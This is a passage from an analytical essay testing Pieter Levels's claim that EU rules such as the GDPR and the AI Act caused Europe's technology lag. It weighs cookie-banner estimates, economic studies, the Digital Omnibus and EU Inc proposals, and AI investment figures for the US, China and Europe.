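In late 2024 levelsio shared a headline on the campaign's Telegram channel, under the comment "Thanks EU regulators", saying that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year clicking cookie banners. The figure came from Legiscope, a company that sells compliance software. Legiscope has since removed the figure from its page and now warns that a reliable EU-wide total would require measuring how often people see banners and how long they spend on them.

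A November 2025 paper by Commission staff, available from the Council of the EU, cites Legiscope and seems to preserve the inputs behind the figure of 575 million hours a year. It assumes that a person visits 100 websites a month and that 85% of them show a banner, which makes 1,020 banners a year. At Legiscope's five seconds each, these take 85 minutes. About 406 million people, or nine in ten people in the EU, would have to spend that long on banners for the total to reach 575 million hours.

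The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses the Commission's own inputs.

| Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| 406 million users, 1,020 banners each, 5 seconds per banner | 575 million |
| 3.5 seconds per banner | 403 million |
| 2 seconds per banner | 230 million |
| Banners on 67% of sites, the share Nouwens and colleagues found | 453 million |
| The same 100 sites every month, each remembering the answer for six months | 96 million |
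| Commission: 337.5 million users, 3.5 seconds per banner | 335 million |

The estimate depends most on how long sites store a visitor's choice. The original formula assumes that every site shows its banner again every month, but people who return to the same sites will often see fewer banners, and people who delete their cookies will see more. The true figure could well be between 100 and 600 million hours.

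The Commission's estimate rests on some of the same assumptions as Legiscope's, so it isn't independent support for that figure. Commission staff valued an hour at €33.50 and counted leisure time at 30% to 70% of that, which gave €3.36 billion to €5.6 billion a year. The upper figure is an arithmetic mistake, since 70% of their €11.2 billion total is €7.8 billion. Euronews (2026) called the Commission's productivity estimate "slightly inflated".

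Even 85 minutes a year is only 14 seconds a day. People are entitled to resent that, but it is weak evidence about Europe's productivity. The direct cost to businesses is also modest. The Commission's staff put it at €1,200 per website over three years, so a founder with five sites would pay €2,000 a year. This excludes lost advertising income, which could matter much more for a publisher.

### What the GDPR cost companies

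The GDPR reaches far beyond banners, and the economic evidence against it is stronger than the evidence about wasted clicks.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, and with half as many launched, users miss some that would have. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, the paper estimated that the GDPR reduced the benefit to users by about a third in the long run. Its main weakness is that the GDPR reached apps across the store at the same time, which makes it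 hard to separate the law's effect from other changes at Google Play.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. Relative to the American trend, EU firms had 17.6% fewer deals a week after the GDPR took effect, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. The fall was sharper for young companies. But the data end four months after the law took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If investors moved money from Europe to America, the comparison also counts it twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

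Later work suggests that some effects faded and others lasted. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the GDPR took effect. The supplier market became 17% more concentrated and Google gained share, but websites' use of suppliers had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found a more lasting change in records from a large cloud provider. European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing, as if data had become 20% more expensive.

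*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) provides the best support for Levels's argument about company size. It compared companies in 61 countries according to how much their industries sold to the EU, and estimated that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by 8%. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much, while large ones had no significant loss, as one would expect if compliance is largely a fixed cost.

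None of these studies puts a value on privacy, even though collecting less data is one of the GDPR's aims. When a firm stores 26% less data, some of the reduction may be from useful analysis it can no longer afford, and some may be old customer records it had no good reason to keep. An app that closed because it couldn't justify reading its users' contacts is an economic loss, but its closure may have improved privacy. The studies show that the GDPR had substantial costs and that small companies probably bore more than their share, but nobody has measured the privacy benefit well enough to tell whether it was worth those costs.

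### The defence of the GDPR

There is some evidence that people use the control the GDPR gives them. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that tracks visitors to travel websites and found that it could see 12.5% fewer people after the law took effect. The people who remained were easier to follow over time and worth more to advertisers, which offset part of the lost revenue, so the industry lost less than the drop in trackable people would suggest.

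The GDPR also gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds on them, correct it and often have it deleted. Muna Turki (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A driver who thinks an app has treated him unfairly has few other ways to find out what it recorded. Under Levels's €10 million exemption, a driver for a smaller platform would lose that right.

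In November 2025 more than 120 organisations, including trade unions, signed an open letter against the Commission's plans to loosen digital law. They argued that the plans would dismantle Europe's main protections against surveillance and data abuse while presenting the change as technical simplification. Tomas Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that civil society groups also called the package the biggest setback for digital rights in EU history. The letter is a statement of principle, so it and the economists' figures don't refute each other.

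### What the EU plans to change

In April 2025 the Commission planned to cut back the GDPR, not to "scrap" it, as Levels wrote that month. Its first proposal, in May 2025, would have exempted more organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of how they process data. The Commission proposed larger changes in November 2025, in the data part of the Digital Omnibus. The position that EU governments agreed in the Council on 21 October 2026 differs a great deal from the Commission's, especially on cookies.

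| | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a site's visitors | Usually needs consent | No consent | No consent |
| Asking again after a refusal | No fixed EU-wide wait | After six months | After four months |
| One choice in the browser | Sites needn't follow it | Sites must follow it, except media | Dropped |
| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymised data |

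Pseudonymised data replaces a person's name with a code. The Commission wanted to treat it as non-personal for a company that can't identify the people behind the codes. Governments refused, with support from the EU's data protection authorities, as Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council does want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. It would also have the Commission report on whether the GDPR's duties are proportionate for small companies, but it would not exempt them.

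The Council would keep the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive but list six purposes that need no consent. Luis Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, says they include measuring advertisements that are based only on the page a visitor is reading. These exemptions answer the critics' best objection, because a small firm that only counts visitors could drop its banner, while sites that track people for advertising would keep theirs.

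The browser setting would have gone further by letting a person refuse tracking once and requiring most websites to obey. Many people who otherwise disagree about the GDPR like this idea. Siegler, who thinks most users don't care about privacy, considers it the obvious answer. The nineteen digital-rights groups behind the "Kill the cookie banner" campaign regard it as the only real simplification in the package, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. Bruegel supports it but warns that some browser makers profit from personal data and could make refusal confusing.

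Much of the advertising industry opposed the setting. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry statement, warned of "handing new leverage to a handful of gatekeeper browsers". The worry is fair, though the Digital Markets Act, which Levels wants to repeal, exists to restrain gatekeepers. Google also lobbied against the setting, and Konrad Kollnig's *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (2026) lists Germany, France and Poland among the governments reported to oppose it. The Commission, which Levels blames for overregulation, proposed to get rid of many banners, and elected national governments blocked the proposal, at least for now.

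None of this was law in December 2026. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate with the Council only after it does. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the campaigners are asking them to put the browser setting back.

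## Whether regulation explains Europe's lag behind the United States and China

When Levels writes that EU laws "directly caused" Europe's decline in technology, he assumes that Europe is far behind both the United States and China. Europe is plainly far behind the United States, and the gap is growing. Whether it is far behind China depends on the measure.

### The size of the gap

The figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Europe includes the United Kingdom except in the last row.

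| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Growth since 2024 | 160% | 32% | 7% |
| Generative AI companies only, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 247 in Germany, France, Italy and Spain |

American AI companies attracted nearly 14 times as much private money as European ones. The growth rates imply that the ratio was between five and six a year earlier. A few very large deals, including the $40 billion OpenAI raised in March 2025, account for part of the jump. European companies attracted more private money than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI warns that these figures leave out China's state-run funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

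A list of notable AI models by the research group Epoch AI includes 30 from China and 2 from Europe, only one of them from the EU. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so Stanford HAI doesn't treat the list as a census, but the gap is wide. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). No European model was that close to the American one.

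The United States also has most of the computing power. It hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. That count doesn't account for their size, but in Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters, the United States had about 75% of the computing power, China had 15%, and the rest of the world, including the EU, had about 10%. Mario Draghi counted only four European companies among the world's top 50 technology companies. When the American chip designer Nvidia reached a value of $4 trillion in July 2025, SAP and ASML, the EU's largest technology companies, were each worth less than a tenth of that.

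Europe has successful AI companies, but it still lags. Mistral, based in Paris, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, according to The Next Web. Lovable, the Stockholm company whose founder signed the letter asking for a pause in the AI Act, reached a valuation of $6.6 billion in December 2025. In September 2025, though, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, while the American company Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion.

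### Draghi's diagnosis

Levels says he had a call with Draghi about the report and presents it as support for his views, but regulation is one of several causes it gives for Europe's lag. Draghi's main explanation is that Europe missed the first internet boom. EU labour productivity reached about 95% of the American level in 1995 and has since fallen below 80%, mostly because the United States built a large technology sector and Europe didn't. Carmakers have led research spending in Europe for two decades, while software and chip companies overtook them in the United States.

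Draghi then explains why new companies haven't filled the gap:

- Europeans save more than Americans, but little of the money reaches start-ups. EU venture capital funds raise about 5% of the world total, against 52% for American funds and 40% for Chinese ones.
- The single market is incomplete, so a company that succeeds in one country meets new rules and costs in the next.
- European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.
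- Too few workers have the necessary skills, and some of the best leave.
- The EU has around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. National governments add requirements of their own, and small companies bear the heaviest burden.

Draghi criticises both the GDPR and the AI Act by name. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules and said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20%, an estimate Demirer and colleagues made from cloud records. This brings him closer to Levels, though Draghi wanted simpler rules rather than none.

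He never says what share of the gap each cause explains, so his report can't settle the dispute. As background to the report, the European Commission lists slowing productivity, demographic change, energy costs and global competition, but not regulation, which it has an obvious interest in leaving out.

### The case against blaming digital rules

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has made the fullest argument against Levels's explanation. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she accepts that the EU regulates technology more strictly and that the United States has the stronger industry, but she attributes the difference to five older features of the American system that Europe has failed to copy, rather than to the rules.

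An American start-up can sell to some 340 million people under largely the same rules and in one language, while a European one has to expand country by country. American start-ups can also raise money from deep capital markets, whereas Europe's are small and split along national lines. If a company fails, American bankruptcy law lets the founder start again fairly quickly, while many European countries have punished failed founders for years. Americans are also generally more tolerant of failure. The United States has attracted talented people from all over the world, and immigrants have founded many of its largest technology companies.

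Bradford concludes that governments don't have to choose between protecting people and encouraging innovation, and should instead address the five other causes she identifies. Levels agrees with much of this. His manifesto asks for a common company form, bankruptcy reform and more skilled immigration, which address three of the five.

She makes a stronger case that other causes matter than that digital rules don't, since a country can have both poor capital markets and bad privacy law. Several of the causes she cites are also laws, though unrelated to data or AI, so a founder who complains about "regulation" in the everyday sense may mean those same laws.

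*The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (Uuk and Tamkivi, 2025) builds on Bradford's list. Risto Uuk leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and Sten Tamkivi is an investor and former early Skype executive. In Estonia, where both come from, founders can register a company online in ten minutes for about €200. In Belgium, they pay over €1,000 in notary fees and must attend meetings in person to open a bank account, which can take weeks. In Greece or Italy, the process can take months. All these countries have the same EU rules, so the difference must come from national ones.

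Uuk and Tamkivi would cut that bureaucracy but keep the safeguards for AI. About ten companies build models powerful enough to face the AI Act's safety and security duties, and those companies can afford independent testing. Uuk and Tamkivi cite a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts agreed that outside assessment reduces systemic risks. They compare dropping outside assessment to no longer checking Chinese toys for hazardous material in the hope that Europe would export more toys.

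This is persuasive about the largest models. But Uuk and Tamkivi say nothing about the high-risk duties, which give Levels his best case.

### The best reply for Levels

Levels's argument can hold even if regulation is only one cause of Europe's lag. Rules could do more damage in Europe because companies there have other problems. Suppose an American start-up raises €3 million and a similar European one raises €1 million. A legal bill of €50,000 takes under 2% of the American company's money and 5% of the European one's. The same law therefore hurts companies more where capital is scarce, and it may make capital scarcer, since investors put less into companies they expect to grow slowly. The fall in venture deals after the GDPR is some evidence of this, though that evidence covers only a few months.

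EU rules can put European start-ups at a disadvantage even though American companies must also follow them when they sell in Europe. An American start-up can grow at home first and deal with the GDPR once it has revenue and lawyers. A company based in the EU has to follow the GDPR from its first customer, even if all its customers are American. The AI Act is less lopsided, because a European provider that sells a system only in the United States generally has no duties under it. But few founders want to ignore their home market.

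Levels also blames regulation for Europe's risk-averse culture. If he is right, Bradford lists an effect of regulation as a separate cause of Europe's lag.

Armin Ronacher, an Austrian programmer and founder, sees culture more as a cause of Europe's laws than a result of them. In *Regulation Isn’t the European Trap — Resignation Is*, Ronacher (2025) writes that Europe is culturally opposed to entrepreneurship and to giving employees shares, and that "our laws reflect that". Law and culture probably influence each other, but attitudes to failure differ a great deal between places with the same EU laws.

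### When the gap opened

Most of Europe's lag predates the GDPR and the AI Act, so those laws cannot have caused most of it. According to Bruegel, Europe accounted for 22% of the world's spending on high-tech research in 2003, against 55% for the United States. In 2013, five years before the GDPR applied, the shares were 18% and 53%, so the gap had grown from 33 percentage points to 35. Google, Amazon and Facebook, and their Chinese counterparts Alibaba and Tencent, were also large companies years before the GDPR applied.

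Levels's defenders could argue that regulation began to hold Europe back earlier. *Who's Leaving Whom in the Dust?*, from the American think tank CSIS, blames the EU's decision in the 1990s to regulate the technology industry. That timing fits better, since the EU adopted its first data protection law in 1995, the year productivity began to fall behind. As evidence, CSIS compares real growth of 19% in the United States with just over 11% in Europe between 2008 and 2018. But the eurozone's debt crisis fell in the middle of that decade and had nothing to do with data protection. CSIS's argument also differs from Levels's, since he mainly blames more recent laws.

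The GDPR came too late to open the investment gap in AI, but it may have made the gap harder to close, since most of the money that has gone into AI since 2013 arrived after the law took effect in 2018. The AI Act is less likely to explain the gap. Its first obligations began in February 2025, and by then American AI companies had attracted $471 billion in private investment since 2013, against about $50 billion for those in the EU. The gap widened greatly during 2025, even though investment in Europe rose slightly, because American investment more than doubled.

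### How freely the rivals operate

China is the hardest case for Levels because it also regulates AI heavily. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This is much closer to compulsory registration "for every single thing" than anything in the AI Act. China also requires labels on AI-generated content, restricts transfers of data abroad and makes companies censor their chatbots. Bruegel writes that companies may train chatbots only on government-approved information, but this overstates the 2023 rules, which require lawful sources rather than approved ones. Bruegel also points out that the government keeps issuing new decrees as problems appear, and this uncertainty should discourage investors.

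Chinese companies nevertheless produced 30 notable models in 2025, and Bruegel put the best of them only two months behind the Americans. A strong AI industry is clearly possible under strict rules. The rules may still hold companies back, but China has advantages that make up for them. The state invests heavily, keeps out many American competitors and supplies industrial electricity at less than half the EU's price. This suggests that a government can regulate heavily and still succeed if it provides enough other advantages, and that Europe doesn't provide enough.

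Light regulation alone doesn't seem to attract much investment, judging by the United Kingdom and Japan. The United Kingdom has no AI Act, though it kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its AI companies attracted $5.9 billion in 2025, more than those of France ($4.4 billion) or Germany ($3.9 billion), but American companies attracted 48 times as much. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that contains no penalties, and its AI companies attracted $1.1 billion, slightly less than Belgium's.

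The United States now restricts AI companies more than Levels's comparison implies. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Europeans that their regulations had made them "late to the race", according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* But in June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary system that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in the national security law publication Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system.

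The AI Act gives European regulators no equivalent power to approve each frontier model before release. For the largest developers, the American system may now be less predictable than the European one. But this has little bearing on Levels's argument about small companies, because a founder who builds a portrait service on someone else's model doesn't need the US government's approval. The American controls also came after the United States had taken the lead, so they can't show that regulation had no effect on which country led.

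### Why founders leave

Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer who created the AI agent OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in February 2026. When people asked why Europe couldn't keep him, he said investment-protection and labour laws would have made it hard to build a company at home. He also complained that Europeans had responded to his work with demands for regulation and responsibility, while Americans were enthusiastic. Levels could fairly cite that complaint in support of his view, but the laws Steinberger named are separate from the AI Act and the GDPR.

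Ronacher lists similar obstacles: notaries, dense bureaucracy, endless identity and money-laundering checks, and laws hostile to employee shares. He says the rules bother him less than the way people resign themselves to them. Levels also stresses attitudes. He told his Product Hunt audience that people abroad were "excited, supportive and wanted to learn" when he described his work.

Draghi comes closest to counting the companies that left Europe. Of 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States, where they could find more capital and a larger market. Most of that period was before the GDPR, and all of it was before the AI Act.

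A few prominent founders aren't a representative sample, and people who leave may give the reasons that sound best. The sample also omits people who never started a company, for whom compliance costs might matter most. The American with the tutoring product stayed out of Europe because of the AI Act, so the Act can influence such decisions. Even so, the founders who explain themselves mostly complain about company law, labour law, tax and attitudes, most of which national governments control. Levels's complaint about law in general is therefore better supported than his complaint about the particular EU laws on his list.

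### EU Inc

EU Inc, the single company form that Levels recommended to Draghi, is the proposal that most directly addresses those complaints. People who disagree with him about nearly everything else support the idea behind it. Bradford regards the divided market as a main cause of the lag, and Uuk and Tamkivi's comparison of Estonia with Belgium is practically an argument for a common form. EU Inc would itself be an EU regulation, so here Levels wants Brussels to make more law to override 27 sets of national rules.

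The Commission published its proposal on 18 March 2026. Founders could register an EU Inc online within 48 hours, for less than €100 and with no minimum capital. The company could offer its staff stock options under a common plan, with tax due only when they sell the shares.

| What Levels asked for | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|
| One company form for the whole EU | Yes, alongside the national forms |
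| Registration online, without notaries or offices | Largely, through a fully digital procedure |
| Tax on stock options only at sale | Yes, under the common plan |
| No corporate tax for three years | No |
| A separate tax system and courts | No, national taxes and courts remain |
| Exemption from the GDPR and the AI Act | No |

The EU Inc proposal would give Levels much more of what he wanted for starting a company than for running one. An EU Inc with a grading tool would have the same duties under the AI Act as any other company, and it would still pay VAT at each customer's national rate. Its founder would save some weeks and perhaps a thousand euros at the start, and might find it easier to raise money abroad because investors would only have to learn one set of company rules. Easier fundraising is probably the largest benefit, but it matters more to a company seeking venture capital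 than to someone like Levels, who has never taken any.

National governments agreed their position on 23 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). Three days later, Euronews' *Can EU Inc still make business easier?* (2026) reported that the plan had stalled in the Parliament because the Legal Affairs Committee had failed to vote on it, leaving it "caught between furious founders and protesting workers". Euronews also reported that some parties and trade unions warn the plan would weaken workers' rights. They have reason to look closely, since a company that can choose where to register might choose a country that gives employees less say on its board.

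EU Inc was not law in December, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) did not list it among the main votes in late November. The Parliament still has to agree a position before negotiating a final text with national governments. Supporters could make agreement easier by guaranteeing existing labour rights, which would cost a one-person company nothing.
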